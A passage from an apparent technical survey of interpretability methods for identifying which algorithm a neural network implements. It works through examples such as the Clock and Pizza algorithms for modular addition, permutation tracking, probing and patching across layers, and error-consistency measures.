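| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other input | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

They replaced the hidden state at the end of the original question with the one from the other input. A positional model should then answer jam, the second item in the original list. A lexical model should look up Ann in the original list and answer ale. A reflexive model should follow the pointer and answer pie. If the replacement has no effect, the answer remains tea.

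In lists of 20 entries, the positional method alone determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, many others were nearby entries, and the lexical and reflexive methods had more influence. Earlier studies had found the clearest evidence for the positional method in lists of two or three entries, where nearly every entry is first or last, so they had pooled results from inputs that almost all favored that method.

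The researchers then wrote a combined model that gives each item in the list a score with three parts, one for each method, and weights that depend on position. This combines blending and switching, since all three methods contribute to every answer but their shares change with the input. The combined model's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the language model's output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. The mixture appeared in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

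### The Clock and the Pizza

In the cases so far, researchers could agree on what the competing algorithms were, but this can be uncertain too, as it is for modular addition, the best-studied task of this kind. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder of a + b after division by 59. A clock does the same with 12, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms for this. Both start by placing each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The choice of k sets how far apart neighboring numbers lie.

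The Clock algorithm adds the angles:

1. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and get sin w(a+b) in a similar way.
2. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The Pizza algorithm averages the points instead:

1. Take the midpoint of the two points. It lies on a line through the center at the angle w(a+b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the center.
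2. Double the angle using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t.
3. Give each c the score |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

The Clock needs multiplication, which a transformer's attention step can provide. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from the network's feedforward units, but it works poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the center, although their sums differ.

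### Why decoding the circle doesn't separate them

Both algorithms use the same circular code for a and b, so a probe that finds it fits both equally well. Probing for the angle sum further along isn't decisive either. The Pizza's doubled vector is the Clock's vector multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. This factor has a mean of about 2/π and a mean square of about 1/2, so a linear probe for cos w(a+b) on a network that runs the Pizza algorithm reaches an R² of

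(2/π)² / (1/2) = 0.81

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for outputs. The Clock's formula explains 0.81 of the variance in an artificial Pizza network's outputs, and the Pizza's formula does as well on an artificial Clock network. A high score for one formula is therefore weak evidence that a network implements that algorithm, and it is more informative to compare the scores of both. Zhong and colleagues took a network with constant attention, which can't multiply its inputs in the attention step, and kept one circle of its embeddings at a time. The Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, and the Clock's explained about 75%.

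They also devised two measures that don't involve decoding. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a small change to a's embedding and a small change to b's embedding affect the output. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the effects are identical and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the measure is lower.

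Distance irrelevance uses the network's score for the correct answer. It divides the score's typical spread among pairs with the same difference a − b by its spread over all pairs. In the Pizza algorithm, the difference largely determines the score, so the ratio is low.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

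### Several imperfect copies at once

A network that runs the Pizza algorithm on a single circle would fail on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other. The constant-attention network avoids this by running several copies of the algorithm on circles with different values of k. On the circle with k = 17, numbers that differ by 26 lie 177° apart, and the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is only 0.03. On the circle with k = 3, the same numbers lie 116° apart and the factor is 0.53, so the copy on that circle can determine the answer.

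Zhong and colleagues measured this by deleting circles. With one circle left, the network got 32.8% of sums right, with three it got 91.4%, and with six it got all of them. A single circle's algorithm accurately describes one part of the network, but someone who tested it alone might think it a bad description of the network because it fails on about two-thirds of sums.

Mixtures of the two algorithms also seem possible. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to full, both measures shifted from the Pizza's range to the Clock's, and some networks fell in between. They suggest that these intermediate networks could run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

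Many networks also fit neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work. In a comparison limited to the Clock and the Pizza, one of the two would still have scored higher for each of these networks.

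### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number by using each of its remainders to narrow down the possible answers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

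This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but circles can do something similar. Each circle puts different numbers next to each other. A neuron tied to one circle responds to the right answer and to others near it on that circle. Neurons tied to another circle respond to a different range, and only the right answer gets strong support from every circle. The researchers call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

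They prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, five randomly chosen circles have at least a 90% chance of making the right answer's score exceed every other answer's by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. Trained networks did use few circles, and the number grew logarithmically with the modulus. In the first layer, neurons from networks of both kinds followed the same formula, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*.

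McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph. Programmers can implement it with different data structures and get quite different machine code, but the algorithm is the same. Their template is broad, but some networks would not fit it. A network that stored a table of answers would not, and networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings use about 29 circles for a modulus of 59, far more than the template requires.

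Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each design and examined the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both examples, the inputs to a group of neurons tied to one circle formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging two points produces, so even the network labelled "Clock" contained the Pizza's intermediate variable.

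When they recalculated the two measures on every possible input, the ranges for constant and ordinary attention overlapped, so neither measure always separated the two designs. On their account, the measures mainly detect whether a network's neurons respond to a and b in the same way. The networks of Sager and colleagues had a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990, well inside the Clock's range, but they receive a and b through separate inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks keep a and b apart in the first layer, which also produces a high value. A high distance irrelevance is therefore good evidence against the Pizza, but it doesn't establish that a network implements the Clock.

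However, the claim that the two kinds of transformer are the same seems too strong. Their average gradient symmetricity still differed substantially, and under ordinary attention some first-layer neurons also responded directly to a + b, as expected if the network partly used the Clock algorithm. These results fit a network that mostly averages but also multiplies a little.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are rivals depends on which variables count as part of the algorithm. If the algorithm is only the narrowing down of the answer on several circles, both versions have the same variables, and no comparison of decoding accuracy could favor one over the other. If it also includes how the network combines the two points on each circle, the versions differ, and they can be tested on nearly opposite pairs, where they diverge. A network with both Clock circles and Pizza circles therefore mixes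 two algorithms if the combining step counts, but follows a single one if it doesn't.

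## Does the order in which variables appear separate the algorithms?

Two algorithms can compute the same variable at different points. The simplest example is the answer itself. A network that solves a task must hold the answer by its last layer, so high decoding accuracy there is consistent with every candidate algorithm. But the candidates may differ in how many answers the network should hold after two layers, or after six.

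Averaging accuracy over layers hides this disagreement. Two variables can have the same average even if one jumps from unreadable to perfectly readable halfway through a 12-layer network and the other becomes readable gradually. A researcher who predicts the accuracy at every layer makes 12 predictions instead of one, and a network running a different algorithm is less likely to match them all.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) compared four algorithms this way. They worked out the curve each would produce, then checked which curves trained transformers produced.

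### Permutations and parity

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. The permutation 213 swaps the first two objects, so it turns ABC into BAC. The permutation 132 swaps the last two, so applying it next turns BAC into BCA.

Composing permutations means applying them one after another, which always gives another permutation. Here the result is 312, because A has moved to third place, B to first and C to second. The order matters, since applying 132 first and 213 second turns ABC into CAB instead.

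Every permutation also has a parity, which is even or odd depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes to produce it. Of the six permutations of three objects, 132, 213 and 321 are odd, and 123, 231 and 312 are even. The parity of a long sequence of permutations depends only on how many of them are odd, not on their order, so parity is much easier to track than the full arrangement.

In the task, a network reads a sequence of permutations and, after each one, gives the current arrangement, called the state. Three objects have 6 possible states, and five have 120. Li and colleagues included five objects because many other tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into the five-object version.

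### Four algorithms and their curves

The sequential algorithm composes one permutation per layer, from left to right. Before the first layer, only the first position holds its state, because that state is the first permutation itself. Each layer adds the next position's state, so the share of states that a probe can read rises linearly with depth.

The parallel algorithm finishes every position after a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. This is possible for three objects because each permutation is a rotation by zero, one or two places, followed by either a particular swap or nothing. A swap followed by a rotation has the same effect as the opposite rotation followed by the swap. A network can therefore move all the swaps to the end, as long as it reverses every rotation that had an odd number of swaps before it. It then needs only the parity of the number of swaps and the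 signed sum of the rotations modulo 3. The signs work much like those in the cumulative algorithm for bracketed sums. Attention can collect information from all earlier positions at once, so neither quantity needs more layers for a longer sequence. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) notes that shortcuts of this kind also exist for four objects, but the group of permutations of five objects lacks the structure they need.

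The associative algorithm works because a network can compose the third and fourth permutations before it has computed the result of the first two. After one layer, each position holds the composition of its own permutation and the one before it. After two layers it holds the composition of the last four, and after l layers the last 2^l. The number of positions that hold the composition of every permutation up to their own doubles with each layer. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) shows by construction that a recurrent network can compose k elements one at a time in k steps, while a layered network can do it in about log k layers by composing neighboring pairs.

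If the permutations are random, an unfinished position contains no information about its state. Knowing the last 16 of 100 permutations doesn't reveal the state, because the first 84 could have produced any arrangement. The probe should score at chance on unfinished positions, for parity as well as for the full state.

The parity-associative algorithm splits the state into its parity and a remainder, which is the other information needed to identify the state. It computes the parity at every position within a few layers by counting odd permutations, and builds up the remainder by doubling. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this algorithm. They deliberately left the rule for combining remainders vague, so its prediction is looser than those of the other three algorithms.

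The table shows the share of 100 positions at which each algorithm has finished computing the state, assuming the parallel steps take three layers.

| Algorithm | After layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | When a probe can read parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% | With the state, or never |
| Parallel | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Everywhere by layer 3 |
| Associative | 4% | 16% | 64% | 100% | With the state, or never |
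| Parity-associative | 4% | 16% | 64% | 100% | Everywhere by layer 3 |

If a 12-layer network gives correct answers at position 100, we can rule out the sequential algorithm without a probe, since one composition per layer would reach only position 13. For three objects, the other three algorithms could all produce those answers. The state curve separates the parallel algorithm from the two doubling algorithms, and only the parity curve separates those two.

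### What the probes found

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations for three objects, and another million for five. They used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small open language model already trained on ordinary text, but they also trained GPT-2 models and networks with random starting weights. They then fitted linear probes at every layer to decode the state and its parity.

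In every network, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth. This fits the two doubling algorithms but not the other two. A researcher who probed only for the state would probably have concluded that all the networks worked the same way.

The parity probes split the networks into two groups. In the group Li and colleagues call parity-associative, parity became readable in the early to middle layers, well before the state did. In the group they call associative, parity became readable only at the last layer or not at all.

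The same difference appears faintly in the state probe's results. With three objects, parity alone narrows six possible states to three. Around the second layer, the probes on parity-associative networks gave the correct state a probability of about 1/3, compared with 1/6 for random guessing. With five objects, the corresponding probabilities are 1/60 and 1/120, a difference that would be hard to see on a curve that runs up to 100%.

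Parity can stay unreadable to a linear probe in a network whose last layer reveals the exact state, even though the state determines the parity. Suppose the hidden states for the six arrangements lie at the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd ones alternating. A linear probe can single out any corner, but no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones. In the parity-associative networks for three objects, the six states instead formed a triangular prism, with the even states on one end face and the odd states on the other.

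### Patching, errors and attention

Li and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the network on the changed version. At one layer, they then replaced the hidden states of the first t positions with those from the original sequence, and measured how far this moved the prediction back toward the original answer.

Under the associative algorithm, the last position in a sequence of 64 permutations gets the first permutation's contribution via position 8 after layer 3 and via position 32 after layer 5. A replacement that stops short of the relevant position should have no effect, so the stretch that has to be restored should double with each layer. Networks in the associative group showed this pattern.

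For the parity-associative algorithm, the prediction depends on whether the original and changed sequences end with the same parity. If they do, only the remainder differs, and the doubling pattern should appear again. If they don't, replacements in a middle region should restore the remainder but come too late to restore the parity. Li and colleagues found both patterns, and in the middle region the networks gave answers with the wrong parity. Patching and probing produced the same two groups in every case.

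The probes indicate that parity is available at roughly layer 2, while patching suggests that the networks computed it at around layers 3 to 5. The variables appear in the same order with both methods.

The networks also divide in the same way by their errors. Accuracy was almost perfect up to a certain sequence length and then fell steeply. In associative networks, accuracy for the state and its parity fell below 98% at the same length, whereas in parity-associative networks the parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the state did. Associative networks also generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative networks.

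To look for a mechanism, Li and colleagues searched for "parity heads", attention heads that look mainly at odd permutations. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest score for each kind of network was:

| | Parity-associative | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 90.1% | 3.3% |
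| Five objects | 83.6% | 5.9% |

The attention patterns in associative networks looked like trees, with later layers connecting positions that were further apart. This evidence is weaker because the plots include only attention weights that were above 0.95 and among the strongest for their positions, and even then some branches crossed or duplicated each other. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap.

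Most of these tests concern parity, so the evidence for two groups of networks is strong. The evidence for doubling comes mainly from the state curves and the patching results.

No network used the fully parallel algorithm for three objects. The parity-associative networks did the first half, computing parity at all positions at once. They could then have added up the signed rotations in parallel too, but apparently built up the remainder by doubling.

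### What determines which algorithm a network learns

Networks with the same design, starting weights and training data sometimes learned different algorithms when the data came in a different order. Li and colleagues tried up to 12 orders. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

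During training, associative networks improved on parity and state together, while parity-associative networks learned the parity for all 100 positions before they learned the state. This difference shows up early, so Li and colleagues sorted most of their networks after 10,000 training steps by comparing the sequence lengths at which parity and state accuracy failed. The proportions therefore come from the networks' errors, not from probes.

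They could also change the outcome by adding another task before the main one:

- Predicting parity first led networks to learn the parity-associative algorithm. It even switched pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one.
- Predicting the next symbol in artificial documents, in which some permutations tended to occur together, led networks with random starting weights to learn the associative algorithm every time.
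- Predicting the next symbol in completely random sequences made no difference.
- Starting with short sequences and moving on to longer ones had no clear effect. Two of five GPT-2 models became associative and three became parity-associative.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, repeated parts of this work. They trained three Pythia-160M networks from random weights on three objects, and only one learned parity first. In a further set of eight, seven did. With five objects, they trained 36 smaller transformers at each of three depths, and none were associative. At each depth, between 28 and 33 learned parity first, and the rest made no real progress. Their training recipe for five objects differed from the original, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that the associative outcome depends on the recipe.

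A researcher who happened to train a single GPT-2 model could therefore have reported either algorithm as the way transformers track permutations.

### What else could produce these curves

Li and colleagues write that their predicted patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a network to implement the corresponding algorithm. An article from MIT, where they work, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*, quotes Belinda Li making the stronger claim that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because several other processes would give similar curves.

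A roughly exponential curve doesn't establish that the network combines blocks in pairs, because an attention step can draw on several positions, so a layer could combine three blocks at a time. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that decides whether two points in a graph are connected. They proved that its reach can triple with each layer, and the versions they trained were reliable up to a distance of 9 with two layers and 27 with three. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), the reach of small transformers trained to find paths through graphs also grew exponentially with the number of layers.

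To cover 100 positions, a network that triples its reach at each layer needs five layers, and one that doubles it needs seven. A network that uses 12 layers only has to multiply its reach by about 1.5 per layer. All three curves would look roughly exponential. The shape is therefore good evidence that a network merges neighboring blocks into longer ones, but weak evidence of how many blocks each layer merges.

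Layers also don't have to correspond to steps of an algorithm. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted linear maps from the hidden states of a shallower language model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers. Stretching would preserve the order in which variables appear, but might change the exact layers where they appear. It is therefore safer to predict that parity can be decoded before state than to predict that 64% of states can be decoded by layer 6.

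Parity may also appear early in a network that never learns to track the exact state over long sequences. Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers on permutations of four objects, where each parity leaves 12 possible states. At positions 17 to 100, linear probes on the last layer identified the parity more than 99.9% of the time, but picked the right state among those 12 only 8.2% of the time, when chance is 8.3%. After five million training steps, one such network still tracked the exact state only up to the ninth permutation.

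A parity curve alone can't distinguish such a network from a parity-associative one, so the state curve also has to reach a high level. Averaging accuracy over positions can hide whether it does, just as it can hide a switch between algorithms. With three objects, a network that tracks the exact state for 39 positions and only the parity for the other 61 would average about 59% state accuracy. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting accuracy separately for each sequence length.

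Zhang and Li also argue for the original choice of candidates. Suppose a network keeps only a partial summary of each block and can always compute the summary of two joined blocks from their separate summaries. They prove that only certain ways of grouping the states allow this. For permutations of three or five objects, parity is the only such summary between no information and the exact state, so any intermediate stage in a network that merges blocks this way must be parity. With four objects, another summary narrows the 24 possible states to four, and one of their transformers learned it. A parity probe would succeed on that network too, because the finer summary determines the parity.

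A network can also implement an algorithm without showing the predicted curve, because a linear probe can miss a variable that the network has learned. In a network that tracked the symmetries of a square, Zhang and Li found a two-valued feature that a linear probe read with only 51.1% accuracy. The feature was a product of two others, like disc color in the Othello network. In Zhang and Li's network, a linear probe could read both of those other features. If a network stored early parity this way, its curves would look like those of the associative algorithm. Its errors could still reveal the early parity, because its parity would stay correct at lengths where its state had failed.

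### Early decoding and late use

A variable can be decodable many layers before the network uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) probed a language model for its estimate of its conversation partner's expertise. The probe was most accurate at layer 8, but changing the hidden states there had no effect on the model's behavior. Such changes began to affect behavior only near layer 36.

A model can also use a variable that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the objects' positions affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from those positions, but they no longer affected the answer.

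Variables that appear in the right order can still mislead. Darade and Thorat decoded the intermediate variables of a digit-extraction formula at depths that broadly fit its steps, but the route they tested from those hidden states to the output didn't carry the variables. The permutation study is less prone to this problem because its patching results show when the hidden states matter, as well as what they contain.

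### Predicted profiles in other tasks

Under some algorithms, decoding accuracy for a variable should rise and then fall across the layers. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the last word of artificial sentences from a known grammar. The standard algorithm for this task first combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, then works back down, using the wider context to correct its guesses about smaller parts. In a transformer that followed this algorithm, the most abstract grammatical variables should be clearest in the middle layers. Probes found this pattern in the fully trained networks. Earlier in training, the networks relied on the last few words and used only the first layers.

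Profiles can also count against an algorithm. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models short texts about seven boxes, with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asked what one box contained. If a model updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads, a probe on the last word of the question should tell which box each object is in. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right less than 30% of the time about objects mentioned in the text. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, although guessing would be right about half the time on that task, compared with about 12% for the first.

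The model could still have worked through the changes to that one box layer by layer, in which case the box's earlier contents should be most readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. But Tang and colleagues found that both were readable in about the same layers, and the same was true of Llama-3.1-70B. The earlier contents probably scored above chance because they overlap with the final ones, which makes the two targets correlated. Tang and colleagues concluded that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once they know which box the question is about.

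They contrast this with the permutation networks, which build up their answer over many layers. They suggest this is because the box texts name every object and describe what happens to it, so a model can often retrieve the answer from earlier in the text. A sequence of permutations never names the object that ends up in a given place, so a network has to compute it.

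## What do the network's mistakes add?

If two algorithms always give the same answer when run perfectly, correct answers can't show which one a network implements. But a network that runs one of them with imprecise numbers, too little memory or unusually long inputs will make mistakes, and the two algorithms go wrong on different inputs and by different amounts. For example, on long sequences, the permutation networks that computed parity separately got the state wrong before they got the parity wrong.

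### How each arithmetic algorithm would fail

Hupkes and colleagues pointed out that the recursive and cumulative algorithms should respond differently to noise and memory limits, but they didn't calculate how differently. One can do this by building a fault into each algorithm and finding the mean squared error of its final answer. The table gives these errors for expressions with nine numbers from −10 to 10, where plus and minus are equally likely. For comparison, always answering 0 would give an error of 330.

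| Fault | Cumulative, left-branching | Cumulative, right-branching | Recursive, left-branching | Recursive, right-branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number in memory gains a random error of variance 0.1 at every word | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| 1% of the modes taken off the stack are wrong | 10 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| The stack keeps only its latest four entries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 550 |
| The algorithm misreads 1% of the operators | 12 | 50 | 12 | 50 |

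(The first row ignores stored zeros. In the third, an empty stack returns 0 and plus.)

In the first row, the error depends on how many numbers the algorithm holds and for how long. The cumulative algorithm holds one number at a time, starting with the first number in the expression, for 25 words in a left-branching expression and 32 in a right-branching one. On a right-branching expression, the recursive algorithm holds up to eight numbers at once, and each accumulates error separately. For expressions of an unfamiliar length, with 18 numbers instead of nine, the predicted right-branching error roughly doubles for the cumulative algorithm, to 6.8, and more than quadruples for the recursive one, to 59.6.

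The cumulative algorithm never uses its stored modes on right-branching expressions, so errors in them don't affect its answer there. If the recursive algorithm's stack is too short, it loses the first few numbers of a right-branching expression. On a left-branching expression, it loses only zeros and pluses, which doesn't change the answer.

The last row must be identical for the two algorithms because misreading an operator amounts to solving a slightly different expression, and the algorithms give the same answer for every expression. Researchers therefore can't use mistakes caused by misread input to tell the algorithms apart, no matter how many they collect.

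### What the GRU got wrong

The GRU made much larger errors on right-branching expressions than on left-branching ones. The exact cumulative algorithm doesn't predict this, since it makes no errors. Adding noise to its total makes right-branching expressions only slightly harder, and adding faults to its stack makes them easier. A recursive algorithm with noisy or limited memory fits the errors better.

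However, the last row suggests another explanation. A number's sign depends only on the operator just before it in a left-branching expression, but on every earlier operator in a right-branching one, where a single failure to switch the mode gives all the later numbers the wrong sign. A cumulative network that sometimes fails to switch would make about four times the squared error on right-branching expressions. Its running total would also be wrong from that point on, which could explain why the probes decoded the correct total so poorly on those expressions.

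This second explanation fits the low decoding score for the recursive result better than the first. A researcher could test it by checking whether the decoded mode is wrong most often near the end of right-branching expressions and whether, once wrong, it tends to stay wrong.

Hupkes and colleagues' other network, which follows the brackets and so has to work recursively, did worse on deeper expressions, but about equally badly in both directions. This doesn't show that recursive GRUs would do the same, because the brackets determine where each result goes in that network, so it needs no stack that could run out of space.

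### Tracing a wrong value to a wrong answer

A stronger test combines the probe with the network's mistakes. When the decoded value is wrong partway through an input, the researcher runs the candidate algorithm from that value on the rest of the input and checks whether the network gives the same wrong answer.

For example, (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) equals −1, and the running total after "3" should be 6. If the probe decodes 8 instead, the cumulative algorithm subtracts the remaining 7 and gets 1, so its answer is also 2 too high.

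The recursive result after "3" should be −1. If the probe decodes 1 instead, the recursive algorithm adds 7 to get 8, then computes 5 − 8 = −3. The error of +2 in the middle becomes −2 at the end because the bracket follows a minus sign.

If the network runs the recursive algorithm, errors in the decoded recursive result should keep their sign when an even number of minuses apply to the current bracket and reverse it when the number is odd. If the sign never reverses, that counts against the recursive algorithm. If errors in the running total carry over unchanged, that is weaker evidence for the cumulative algorithm, because the recursive algorithm's memory also determines the total.

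Long expressions are hard for both the network and the probe, so both would make larger errors on them even if the decoded value had nothing to do with the network's answer. The sign of the errors matters because difficulty alone doesn't explain why they would be in a particular direction.

The probe's own mistakes weaken the relationship. If the decoded error is the network's error plus an independent probe error, the slope of the answer's error against the decoded error is

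slope = variance of network error / (variance of network error + variance of probe error)

With equal variances, an error that passes fully into the answer would produce a slope of only 0.5. The researcher should also decode at a point well before the last word, because at the last word the running total is the answer, and the probe is nearly a copy of the network's own output layer.

### Where a language model loses the subject's number

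In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) connected decoding to a language model's mistakes. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "The list of names is long". A noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, such as "names", is called an attractor because it can draw the model toward the wrong verb form.

The study used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that other researchers had trained to predict the next word. A sentence counted as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The test set had 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense variants, which kept the grammar but replaced the words at random. The model got 78.1% of the originals and 70.7% of the variants right.

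The researchers fitted linear probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, using 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They then scored the probes separately on the sentences the model got right and the ones it got wrong. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Hidden state | Probe accuracy, model right | Probe accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, output | 0.74 | 0.57 |
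| First layer, memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Second layer, output | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Second layer, memory cell | 0.91 | 0.65 |

An LSTM's memory cell is a second vector that the network carries from word to word. The gates showed the same difference, with 0.86 or 0.87 against about 0.60 in the second layer.

These averages show that the decoded number and the model's choice tend to be wrong on the same sentences. To find where the number goes wrong, Giulianelli and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each position, using sentences with an attractor three words after the subject, and tested every probe at every position. On sentences the model got wrong, probe accuracy was already lower than on those it got right at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. On the other sentences, the attractor caused only a slight dip.

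The below-chance scores mean that the probe usually decodes the attractor's number instead of the correct one. The researchers took them to mean that the hidden states no longer contained any information about number, but a probe with no information would score about 50%. The test of signed errors is meant to detect this pattern, in which the hidden state holds a specific wrong value and the model chooses the verb that matches it.

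Testing the probes at other positions also showed that the model's encoding of grammatical number changes after the subject. Probes fitted at the subject did poorly later in the sentence, while those fitted between the subject and the verb worked well at each other's positions. A researcher who used only a probe fitted at the subject might have concluded that the model loses this information in every sentence.

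If the trouble starts at the subject, correcting the hidden state there should prevent some of the mistakes. The correction worked like this:

1. Run the model up to the subject and stop.
2. Use the probes to predict the verb's number from the outputs and memory cells of both layers.
3. Compare the prediction with the correct number, and calculate how each activation affects the probe's error.
4. Shift the activations slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
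5. Let the model read the rest of the sentence.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense variants. The probes also stayed more accurate for the rest of the sentence, even on the gates, which the researchers hadn't changed directly. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but now gave "suggests" a clearly higher one.

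The gain of 7.3 points on the 41 original sentences amounts to only three sentences. The gain on the variants, 18 sentences out of 369, is firmer evidence. A change of the same size in a random direction would have been a useful control. The researchers also need to know the right answer to make the correction, so it shows that the model uses the information the probes found, but not how the model computes it.

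### Measuring whether two systems make the same mistakes

A researcher can also test a candidate algorithm without decoding anything, by adding a realistic fault to it and checking whether it then fails on the same inputs as the network. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure of this overlap in errors, called error consistency.

Two accurate systems agree on most inputs even if their mistakes are unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

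c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency corrects the observed agreement, c_obs, for chance, just as the gain formula corrects a probe's score for its baseline:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two systems that are each 90% correct, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 91% of inputs, κ = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. On 200 inputs, each system makes 20 mistakes, and 11 are on the same inputs, compared with two expected by chance.

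Geirhos and colleagues applied this to people and image classifiers. One of the classifiers, CORnet-S, was of special interest because it had done very well on a benchmark that includes how accurately a model predicts activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, they found:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
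| ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made almost the same mistakes as the ordinary classifier, and the overlap between its mistakes and people's was close to chance. A model can therefore predict brain activity well and still make quite different mistakes from people. Similarly, a candidate algorithm's variables could be highly decodable from a network even if the algorithm and the network make different mistakes.

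The researchers describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to use the same algorithm. They are not sufficient because different algorithms can produce the same output, as Quicksort and Mergesort do when they sort a list. "Necessary" needs a qualification, because if a network's mistakes come from random noise, a second copy with different noise will make different mistakes, and κ could be close to 0. Running the faulty candidate algorithm twice with different noise shows how high κ can realistically get.

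Unequal accuracies also limit κ. A network that is 95% correct and a candidate that is 80% correct can't agree on more than 85% of inputs, so κ can't exceed 0.35. The researcher should first adjust the candidate's fault until the accuracies match.

### Shared hard inputs and rare mistakes

A high κ can simply reflect inputs that are hard for every classifier. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found that all the classifiers it studied got the same 46.0% of test images right and the same 11.5% wrong in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers differed clearly only after both groups of images were removed.

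Suppose two classifiers both get those easy images right and those impossible ones wrong, and each gets 70% of the rest right, independently of the other. Each is then 76% correct overall, and they agree on 82% of images, compared with the 63% expected by chance. κ is therefore 0.51, even though their errors are unrelated on the images that could distinguish them.

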